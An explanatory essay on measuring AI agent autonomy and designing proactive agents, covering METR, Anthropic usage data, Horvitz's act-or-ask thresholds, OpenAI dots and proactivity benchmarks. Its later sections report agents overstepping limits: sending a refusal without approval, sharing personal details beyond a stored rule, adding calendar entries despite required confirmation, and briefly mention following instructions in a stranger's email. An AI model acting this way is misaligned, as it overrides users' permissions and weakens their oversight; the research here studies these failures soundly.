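In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model can do. But it judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that their update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

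The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of five hours could then be about two hours or eleven and a half in reality.

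The same proportional increase in task length can require very different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from two minutes to 30. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

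METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score them. The people who set the task times also start with no knowledge of the project, much like a new hire. Moving a meeting might take a human secretary four minutes, but only because the secretary already knows which colleagues mind having their meetings moved.

### What users let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined real use of the company's models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public interface through which other companies' software calls Claude, but could not link these calls into sessions. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data themselves.

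The study timed each Claude Code "turn", which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

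Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that people move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

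Claude also limited its own independence by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. These counts do not show whether it stopped at the right moments.

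Across the sampled tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. This figure is probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. On high-complexity tasks, 67% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

Counting by tool call skews the sample toward agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as an assistant that sends one irreversible message. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls. The study also covers only one provider, Anthropic, which can see only what passes through its own interface. A customer's staff may review an action later without Anthropic knowing.

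Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, covers the company's own research staff. Until June, their agents' total running time was less than the total time worked by humans. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. These staff are unusually heavy users, and running four agents at once raises the total even if someone checks on each agent every ten minutes.

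### Do people hold agents back?

Anthropic concludes from its data that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If this is correct, users could safely supervise agents less.

Anthropic suggests that the latitude agents are given lags behind their ability, partly by comparing METR's five-hour figure for Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th-percentile turn in its own study, which lasts about 42 minutes. But the five hours are a human's working time, and the 42 minutes are the agent's. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent eight times as fast would finish a five-hour task in under 40 minutes, so a 42-minute turn might already use everything the model can do. Running time also depends on the speed of the model and of the user's computer. Anthropic accepts in a footnote that neither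 figure supports conclusions about the other, but still says in the main text that together they suggest a lag.

The study's better evidence for an overhang is the steady growth of the longest turns. If new models alone had caused this growth, turn length should have jumped with each release. Something else probably contributed, such as growing trust or product improvements, though a seven-day average and gradual switching between models would also blur a jump. Inside Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But one would expect the same without an overhang if people relaxed their supervision as fast as the agent improved.

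Later figures from real work suggest less independence, at least for long tasks. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Its October estimate of the share of tasks of that length completed without any human help was 35%, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

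In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data from inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the extrapolations convert scores on a general capability index into hours and the companies' staff set different tasks from METR's. It is more believable that the extrapolated horizons are too long, since METR itself found that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

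None of this rules out an overhang, because people may intervene when the agent doesn't need it. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents comparable tasks with and without approval prompts, then comparing the results and the damage. Until then, an overhang seems likely for short coding tasks, where failed tests expose mistakes, and doubtful for long, open-ended work.

### Reading the orchestration code

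In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess an agent without running it. They read the orchestration code, the part of the harness that passes text between models, tools and users, and grade it on two attributes of impact and three of oversight. Their pilot used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents.

| What the reviewer grades | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
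|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Runs any code |
| Impact: environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Isolated container | Internet and the host machine |
| Oversight: orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit |
| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
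| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Most grades come from particular settings. For example, AutoGen has a parameter for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never", and a reviewer can find it with a text search. This takes little effort, and a dangerous agent can do no harm during the assessment because the reviewer doesn't run it.

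Three researchers graded ten applications. Eight received the highest grade for actions, and seven received the highest grade for the human-in-the-loop attribute. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that the people who write the defaults have considerable influence over how much supervision agents get. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container.

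The graders' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that the standard settings do not show. The 0.30 score may also overstate the disagreement, since kappa tends to fall when nearly every case belongs in the same grade.

Some of the difficulty is conceptual. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and answer that it may depend on which actions need approval. A program can also consult its user through one agent while several others work out of the user's sight. Code that offers both manual and automatic approval is the same whether the user is a beginner who reads every prompt or an expert who has turned the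 prompts off.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot read the code of a closed product, so they depend on its documentation. The AI Agent Index, a survey by Staufer and colleagues, used public information and correspondence with developers to place 30 products on Feng and colleagues' levels. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at level 1 or 2 while a user was designing an agent, but at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was deployed.

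Developers published much less about safety. The index counted 13 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of them had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers or outside testers may have run tests without publishing the results, but a buyer cannot tell whether they did.

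### Signs of proactivity and learning

These methods provide little evidence about whether agents start work on their own. Every METR task begins with an instruction, so an agent gets no credit for noticing a need by itself. Anthropic's turn lengths come from interactive sessions, in which a person is present and making requests.

The sampled tool calls are more informative. Anthropic had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy, and some of the highest averages went to agents that checked a system's health at regular intervals (8.0) or watched an inbox and alerted staff to urgent messages (7.5). But autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7, and a trader may have explicitly asked for it. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an agent found its own work or was given a broad assignment.

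Agents' learning is even harder to see in these data. METR's six runs of each task are independent, so an agent can't use what it learns in one run in the next. Anthropic's curves show change as users gain experience. If an agent had also been storing its user's preferences, fewer interventions might mean that the user trusted it more, that it had learned what the user wanted, or both.

A code reviewer could look for a scheduler or a memory the agent can write to, though neither is among the five attributes Cihon and colleagues grade. Finding a memory would show that the agent can change, but not what it has stored since its release. To find that out, an evaluator would have to save a copy of the mail assistant in March, give the copy and the working version the same requests in October, and compare what they do.

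## How an agent starts work without being asked

A language model runs only when a program calls it. For an agent to start work by itself, its harness must call the model without a user message, and the model must then find something worth doing. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity by the aim of the behaviour rather than its success, so an agent that guesses a need wrongly still counts as proactive.

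Oh and colleagues describe each instance of unrequested help in terms of five choices. The table shows these choices for the mail assistant on the night its owner's flight is cancelled.

| Dimension | Options | The cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Part of the user's current task, or a separate one | Separate: the owner is asleep |
| Anticipation horizon | Needed now, later in the same active period, or after it | After it: the owner needs a plan by breakfast |
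| Activation trigger | User's request, outside event, or the agent's own review | Event: the airline's email |
| Processing timing | While the user is active, or while the user is away | While the owner is away |
| Intervention depth | Prepare material, suggest an action, or execute it | Suggest: a new itinerary waits for approval |

Most combinations of these choices are possible. If the same email arrived at noon, the assistant could still wait to search for flights until the owner stopped work, or it could rebook immediately and report afterwards.

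### What starts the work

A user's request can lead to work beyond the request. For example, a user asks for a meeting with their accountant, and the assistant notices that a form the accountant needs has never arrived. An event trigger starts work through a rule in the harness, such as "when a new message comes in, call the model and show it the message".

The third kind of trigger is a timer that makes the agent check for anything that needs attention. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running a personal agent on one's own device, call this a heartbeat. Each time the timer goes off, the harness calls the model with a standing instruction to look over whatever it can access and to stop if nothing needs attention. This is broader than a scheduled job such as "send the sales figures every Monday", which only repeats an earlier request.

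A heartbeat can find needs that don't trigger an event. If the landlord never replies about the deposit, nothing arrives in the inbox to start the assistant, so only a review will catch the missing reply. But a heartbeat every half hour means 48 model calls a day, and most of them will probably find nothing. A longer interval requires fewer model calls but leaves urgent matters waiting longer. Oh and colleagues therefore treat the choice of trigger as a decision about how much computing the agent uses as well as which needs it will discover.

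### From a trigger to an action

Oh and colleagues describe what happens next with three equations, which repeat at every step. The equations start from the context, which is everything the agent has on record, including past conversations, stored memory, tool results and unfinished work.

1. The agent turns the context into a description of the situation: what the user is trying to do, how busy they seem, which deadlines are near and what they have allowed.
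2. It selects an action using both the description and the full context. The selection is probabilistic, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.
3. The system adds the action and its results to the context, along with any feedback from the user. The next step begins from this updated record.

One step may take several model calls. The available actions include postponing work and doing nothing. Doing nothing is worth listing explicitly because a model told to look for useful work may otherwise always find some.

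The description of the situation mixes facts with guesses. For example, the owner has told the assistant that it may answer colleagues, but the assistant is guessing that the owner is too busy to talk, perhaps because messages have gone unopened for three hours. Oh et al. want systems to keep facts and guesses separate and to update both, because a guess about attention can be out of date within minutes.

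The agent next guesses what the user needs, then decides when to do the work and when to show it. In an example from the paper, an agent notices at nine in the evening that a researcher's draft lacks a summary and some ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. The researcher is busy, and the main experiments are using the graphics processor. The agent waits until the researcher is asleep and the processor is free, then runs the ablations and drafts the summary.

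It also takes the two results to different depths, putting the experimental results straight into the appendix but leaving the summary for the researcher to review. Depth can vary from task to task because people delegate some tasks more readily than others. A software developer might let an agent edit test code without review but insist on reviewing changes to the application. If the developer starts reviewing the test edits too, the agent should probably treat this as a sign of reduced trust.

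The framework scores an agent design on a weighted sum of three things: whether it does useful work correctly, whether it uses computing at sensible times, and whether it keeps the user's trust. The score can be used to compare whole designs, but it doesn't set thresholds for when an agent should move from silence to a suggestion, or from a suggestion to an action.

### A rule for when to act

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research supplied such a rule in 1999. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that worked inside the mail and calendar software Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct.

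To choose, Horvitz compares expected values. Either the user wants the help or does not, and the program either acts or does not, which gives four outcomes, each with a value. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help. Let *G* be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user wants it, and *L* the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting is better than doing nothing when

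p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (G + L). If a wrong action costs four times what a right one saves, the program should act only above 4/5, or 0.8.

Besides acting or staying silent, an agent can ask the user. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but helps less than doing what the user wanted. There are therefore two thresholds, one between silence and asking and one between asking and acting.

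Suppose the mail assistant is considering an unrequested booking. A correct booking saves the owner 10 minutes. A wrong one takes up 40 minutes, since the owner has to cancel it and apologise to the people involved. If the assistant suggests the booking instead, the owner spends 2 minutes reading the suggestion, whether or not it is correct. If the assistant does nothing, the owner neither saves nor loses time. The probability that the booking is correct is *p*. We also assume that the owner always judges a suggestion correctly and that an accepted suggestion saves the same 10 minutes.

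1. Booking is worth 10p − 40(1 − p), which simplifies to 50p − 40.
2. Suggesting is worth 10p − 2, because the owner gets the benefit only when the booking is right but always spends the 2 minutes.
3. Suggesting beats silence when 10p − 2 > 0, so when p is above 0.2.
4. Booking beats suggesting when 50p − 40 > 10p − 2. That gives 40p > 38, so p must be above 0.95.

The assistant should therefore stay silent below 0.2, suggest between 0.2 and 0.95, and book above 0.95. If it couldn't ask, it would book from 0.8 upwards. At exactly 0.8, booking is worth nothing on average and a suggestion is worth 6 minutes, so being able to ask removes much of the reason to act alone.

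The upper threshold has a simple general form. Asking always costs the reading time, *c*. Acting without asking costs *L*, but only in the fraction 1 − p of cases where the agent is wrong. Acting alone is better when (1 − p) × L < c, or

p > 1 − c/L

The 10 minutes saved don't affect whether the assistant should ask before booking. A more useful booking is more worth suggesting, but its usefulness doesn't give the assistant any more reason to book without asking.

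Now suppose the action is irreversible, such as buying a nonrefundable plane ticket, and a mistake would be as bad for the owner as losing 2,000 minutes. The upper threshold rises to 1 − 2/2,000, or 0.999. The lower one stays at 0.2, because a bad suggestion still wastes only 2 minutes. As the possible loss grows, the upper threshold approaches 1, and in practice the assistant should always ask before acting.

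When the owner is busy, the formula makes the assistant interrupt less but also make more bookings without permission. If reading a suggestion takes 6 minutes of concentration instead of 2, the lower threshold rises to 0.6 and the upper one falls to 0.85. At 8 minutes, the range in which the assistant should ask disappears. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when someone is deep in another task, which pushes the upper threshold back up. If that harm doubled to 80 minutes, the upper threshold would be 0.925 for a 6-minute interruption. Whether a busy person should get more or fewer unapproved actions therefore depends on how much the interruption time and the harm each increase, which few designers have measured.

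### What the rule needs

The rule assumes that *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the bookings an agent rates at 0.95 should turn out to be right. This can easily fail when the training data differ from real use. LookOut's initial training data contained about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. Suppose only one message in ten calls for it in a real inbox. A classifier that isn't adjusted for this difference will rate some messages at 0.95 when the true probability is about 0.68, because the odds of 19 to 1 have to be divided by nine. LookOut could reduce such errors by storing a message as a relevant example for later training if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

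LookOut left a draft for the user to save, so the main uncertainty in *p* was whether the user wanted it. A modern agent that books the meeting itself must also get the details right, so its *p* has to cover both. If it is 97% sure of each, and the two are independent, *p* is about 94%, and the assistant in the example should ask.

Very high thresholds are nearly impossible to check with one person's data. An assistant that makes five bookings a week would take almost four years to make a thousand, and at a true success rate of 0.999 it would get one wrong on average. A developer can pool data from many users, but the pooled figure may not fit a user with unusual habits. When a language model writes out a probability, that number may also have no reliable relation to how often the model is right.

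The other missing quantity is how much an interruption disrupts the user. The 2 minutes in the example cover only reading, but someone who was concentrating also needs time to get back to work. Horvitz studied part of this problem by timing how long people looked at a message before they called up the scheduling service. The delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, so LookOut could wait longer before offering help with a long message. Users could have it fit a timing model to their own behaviour, or set the thresholds themselves. This helps LookOut choose when to offer help, but doesn't measure how much a badly timed offer disrupts the user.

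*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants, builds on the same rule that an agent should intervene if and only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. The survey finds two bodies of research that hardly cite each other. Work from 1999 to 2017 modelled the cost of interruption rigorously, but the machines of the time could do little once they had interrupted. Work since 2024 has capable agents, but no study combines the different parts of the cost, such as false alarms, mental load and computing.

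An contrasts this with mobile health, where researchers can randomise when an app prompts someone and compare the results on a validated short-term outcome. General assistants have no such outcome. Counting accepted suggestions is an imperfect substitute, because people also accept suggestions when refusing takes effort, and a rejected suggestion may still have reminded them of something. Until researchers agree on an outcome, an agent that learns when to speak will learn from a proxy chosen for convenience.

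### Working while the user is away

An agent that prepares in the background avoids much of the interruption problem. Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sleep-time Compute* that a model often has the relevant material long before anyone asks about it. A coding assistant, for example, has access to the codebase all night but doesn't start reasoning until the programmer types a question. The programmer may then wait several minutes for an answer.

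With sleep-time compute, the model gets the material before the user asks a question. It infers what the user is likely to ask, reasons about the material and writes a new version that includes its conclusions. When a question arrives, the model answers from this version and needs less new reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method reached equal accuracy on reasoning benchmarks with about a fifth of the computing at question time, and that the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5 when several related questions shared the preparation.

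Both savings depend on people asking the expected questions. Suppose an answer from scratch takes 10 units of computing, and overnight preparation takes 20 and reduces each later answer to 2. One question then uses 22 units with preparation and 10 without. Preparation saves computing only from the third question on, when the totals are 26 and 30. According to the guide, the method works best when the material strongly limits what people will ask, so it suits an airline's cancellation notice better than a whole inbox.

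Sleep-time compute can make it worthwhile for an agent to act on low-probability guesses, though it does not by itself make the agent proactive towards its user, who may still ask every question and just get faster answers. In the booking example, a suggestion was worth making only above a probability of 0.2, because it used the owner's attention. A draft the owner doesn't read uses no attention, so the assistant can look up flights when the chance that the owner will need them is one in ten, as long as the work takes little compute. It can then mention the flights only if the airline's next message makes a cancellation likely.

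Oh and colleagues use "sleep time" for any period between the active phases of a user's work, so a long weekend counts but a two-minute pause between emails does not. They define it as time when background work does not compete with the user's own tasks for computing. This definition suits an otherwise idle graphics processor better than a subscription. If the owner's plan includes a fixed number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per week, any tokens the agent uses on Sunday night are unavailable to the owner on Monday.

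### Always-on assistants in 2026

Consumer products now combine these parts. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo described an early example, OpenAI's Pulse, which used a user's email and calendar to work without being asked and adjusted to feedback. OpenAI went further on 29 September 2026 with dots, personal agents that keep running between conversations. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide.

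Dots use all three kinds of trigger. A user can message one in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams. Events can also start one. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), an essay on another workplace-software company's blog, quotes OpenAI as saying that its internal dots start investigating as soon as a bug appears in Slack. Dots also review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026).

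In this background phase, which OpenAI calls proactive research, a dot reads the connected apps with read-only tools. It can gather material and make suggestions, but it can't use those tools to change a calendar or send a message. This limits what the agent can do when nobody is watching, even if the model badly misjudges what its user wants.

Other controls apply when a dot is about to act. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can write for their own dot and a separate check before it takes an action. Keverenge reports that sensitive actions need approval, and Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports the same for purchases made through ChatGPT's Wallet feature. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices without being asked that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300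 less, and checks the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request once the user approves. An early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after getting approval.

An agent can take some actions without approval. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. When the journalist Casey Newton tried a dot, it declined a radio request that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Newton could still discard the draft, but the dot had already sent the refusal to the radio station.

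These controls depend on the type of action, whereas Horvitz's rule depends on the probability that the user wants it. Requiring approval for every purchase is equivalent to setting the upper threshold for purchases to 1. This requirement needs no calibrated estimate and users can understand it, which is probably why it suits a product for millions of people. But controls based on type are crude. The dot must ask about a routine order even when it has every reason to expect that its user wants it, and it might act on a weak guess if no rule classes the action as sensitive.

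A dot's permissions also grow with use. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a new dot could use only its own virtual computer at first and asked for access to other tools as tasks required them. The requests felt natural and did not annoy him. This is a good way to avoid granting everything on the first day, though after some months a user may forget how much access they have granted. A dot's knowledge of its user starts with ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the background process that compiles this memory from past chats into a summary the user can review and correct.

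An agent that looks for its own work uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz this was one reason for the limited launch, and the company credits efficiency improvements for the wider release in December. With OpenClaw, the person who runs the agent pays for the computing, chooses the interval between heartbeats, and decides which tools the agent may use without asking.

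Meta's consumer agent, Muse, is free, and Mark Zuckerberg plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, Newsroom America reports. In Horvitz's rule, the gains and losses are the user's. A company that earns money from each purchase has a reason to overvalue a suggested purchase and undervalue the user's 2 minutes. Even a small bias of this kind would lower the threshold for suggesting purchases, and a user who saw only the suggestions would find it hard to detect.

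## What goes wrong when agents act unasked

An agent can learn from a request what its user wants, when, and roughly how far to go, and that the work comes from the user. An agent that starts work unasked has to judge all of this itself, and it can get any of it wrong. The mail assistant might rebook a flight its owner had already decided to skip, interrupt a meeting with a trivial question, buy a ticket when it should have suggested one, or follow instructions in a stranger's email.

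### The wrong need

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find a problem that nobody has pointed out. Its benchmark, PROBE, has 1,000 invented workplace cases. In each, the model gets a description of the user's job and colleagues, a menu of about 25 actions, and about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents. A few of the documents contain evidence of a problem, such as missing paperwork. The model must find them, identify the problem and choose the one action that resolves it, with the right details.

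The best models in the test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40% on the final step. Both are long out of date, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the score. When models misidentified a problem, they got its root cause wrong 74% of the time on average, and they often attributed the problem to the wrong person. When they identified a problem correctly, only about a tenth of their remaining errors came from choosing the wrong type of action, and missing details were much more common.

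Much of the difficulty came from the amount of reading. Three people who worked from summaries of about 1,000 tokens, instead of the full 100,000, averaged 0.71 on identifying the problem and 0.67 on resolving it. Every case in PROBE contains a real problem, so the results don't show how often a model would report one that doesn't exist.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real work, with 28,528 events from over 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students. Each time a volunteer turned to an AI chatbot counted as a moment of need. Models received the preceding five minutes of activity and had to predict whether the person wanted help and what kind, such as looking something up or writing code. With prompting alone, the best model predicted the kind of help correctly 38% of the time.

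A small open model reached 42% after fine-tuning on 741 real examples, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on the same number of synthetic ones. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks built from invented cases, including PROBE. But the real records are also incomplete, because people need help with things they would never ask a chatbot about.

An agent can also misjudge a need because it never learned a relevant preference. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who dislikes crowded or loud events but has never mentioned it. The agent later accepts an invitation to a crowded event while the user is offline.

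To measure this problem, Wu and colleagues gave 20 invented users a total of 284 hidden preferences. Each agent first helped a user with ordinary tasks and could ask about anything. It then handled new tasks that depended on the hidden preferences, when it could no longer ask the user. Eight agents passed 15.0–23.7% of these tasks, but 82.5–96.7% when the researchers told them the relevant preference. The first range is low partly because the researchers kept only tasks on which an agent unaware of the preference would tend to choose wrongly.

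Even when told they could ask about lasting preferences, six of the eight agents asked at most about one such question every seven sessions. When the researchers required a question in every session, seven agents complied, but only 6–10% of their questions uncovered a hidden preference. Neither allowing nor requiring questions closed more than 15.5% of the gap between agents that had to find out a preference and agents that already knew it. However, the early tasks were not written to hint at the preferences, so even a thoughtful human assistant would have had to guess what to ask.

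### The wrong moment

Tang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when to offer help. The best prompted model correctly judged whether a person wanted help 64.4% of the time, in a test where the person wanted it about half the time. Many of the others offered help almost every time. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, offered help in 96% of the cases where it was wanted, but only 53% of its offers were wanted, barely more than the half or so it would have achieved by always offering.

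The model's offers would be even less accurate in ordinary use, where people want help less often. If one moment in ten called for help and the model raised false alarms at the same rate as in the test, only about 11% of its offers would be welcome. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because the researchers deliberately chose moments when no help was needed that resembled moments when it was.

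Later studies found the same tendency. *ProEvent* (2026), a benchmark on keeping a timetable up to date during a conversation, found that nearly all models acted needlessly more often than they failed to act when needed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 deleted an event from the timetable, it was right only 38% of the time.

In *HALO* (Pei, Wang et al., 2026), 20 people judged 8,000 responses from ten models to invented everyday situations. The judges accepted 73% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did nothing in 30% of cases. Qwen 3.8-27B did nothing in only 0.4%, so it never missed a need by staying silent, but the judges accepted just 55% of its responses. Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far, and help came too early almost three times as often as too late. The scenarios deliberately included moments that were too early or too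 late for help, so these proportions don't estimate how often each mistake happens in daily life.

Oh and colleagues followed agents over longer periods in Proactivity-Gym, a simulated environment with ten scenarios that each last seven to ten days. Each scenario has three versions, whose users differ in how much they want to delegate. They tested nine models in up to three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw) and ran each of the 23 combinations 90 times. The table averages each model's results over its harnesses.

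| Model | Task capability (0–100) | Timing | Matches preferred depth | Trust, rated by AI judges (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.6 | 10.8% | 46.8% | 3.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.5 | 3.7% | 46.1% | 3.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% | 3.51 |
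| Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.8 | 2.4% | 45.3% | 3.10 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 22.4 | 0.9% | 38.9% | 2.87 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% | 1.85 |

Task capability covers finding needs and doing useful work on them. The timing score covers only one point in each scenario, when two tasks compete for the same limited time or resource. In one scenario, a shopper has 20 minutes free on the phone and must review a purchase before orders close at noon. Discussing the warranty would fill the whole session but can wait until Sunday. The agent scores only if it turns to the purchase and explicitly postpones the warranty discussion.

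Across all combinations, agents took up the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11% of the time. An agent can therefore get a low timing score even if it chose the right task, because it never mentioned the second one. Timing scores also varied with the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 41% in Claude Code and 62% in OpenClaw. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main runs. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's timing score in Codex rose from 10% to 17%.

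Oh and colleagues tested how much timing matters to people by asking 30 participants which help they would accept in a series of scenarios. Participants accepted correct help in 26.7% of responses when it competed with their current work for computing power or a usage allowance, but accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8%, even though it contained errors they would have to fix in the morning. In a separate comparison, 64.4% of responses favoured overnight help even when immediate help took only ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline. One participant who preferred immediate help pointed out that nobody can correct an agent midway if it goes wrong overnight.

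### The wrong depth

Even Claude Opus 5 chose between preparing, suggesting and executing as its user preferred in only about half its tasks. Many of the errors came from doing too little. When the user had delegated execution, agents made no valid attempt to execute in 77% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%.

This is compatible with Pei and colleagues' finding that agents mostly do too much, because their data contain both errors. Among responses that came at the right time but still failed, 53% of reminders offered too little help and 76% of executed actions went too far. The models seem to be generally poor at judging how much to do, so making them more cautious or bolder in all cases would fix one error and worsen the other.

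An agent can exceed its permission by adding a few words to a message. In one scenario, a stored rule allowed the agent to send a family message containing only the phrase "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8-27B sent only that phrase. Claude Opus 5.5 had also read the rule, but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning. The extra details might well have been useful, but the user had not agreed to share them.

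Participants in Oh and colleagues' study reacted strongly to such mismatches. They read simulated week-long logs in which the agent always did its work correctly but sometimes ignored the user's wishes about approval. In one log, a language student asks the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking and reports it afterwards.

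In one study, average trust in the agent fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when a mismatched action followed a matched one, but rose by only 1.27 when a matched action followed a mismatched one. In logs where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as appropriate. Mismatches included needless requests for approval as well as overstepping, so these averages don't isolate the effect of overstepping.

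Another comparison does separate the two errors. Participants chose between an agent that did incomplete work at the right depth and one that did complete work at the wrong depth. When the user required approval, they chose the incomplete work 68.3% of the time. When the user had delegated everything, they chose it only 15.0% of the time, otherwise accepting an agent that asked unnecessarily. This fits Horvitz's rule from the previous section that an unsure agent should usually ask.

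The human study is small. Most of the participants were students, all knew AI tools well, and they imagined being the user instead of using the agent themselves. The direction of the results is believable, but the size of the effects may not hold for other people or for real losses. The simulation also has weaknesses, because a language model, Qwen 3.8-27B, plays the user, approvals follow fixed rules, and the same model is one of the two AI judges that do much of the scoring. One judge found that agents chose the urgent task 57% of the time, and the other found 31%. The judges also gave Claude Opus 5 a trust rating of 4.25 out of 5, though it did not match the user's preferred depth in nearly half its tasks. AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for people in measuring how much trust users lose when an agent oversteps.

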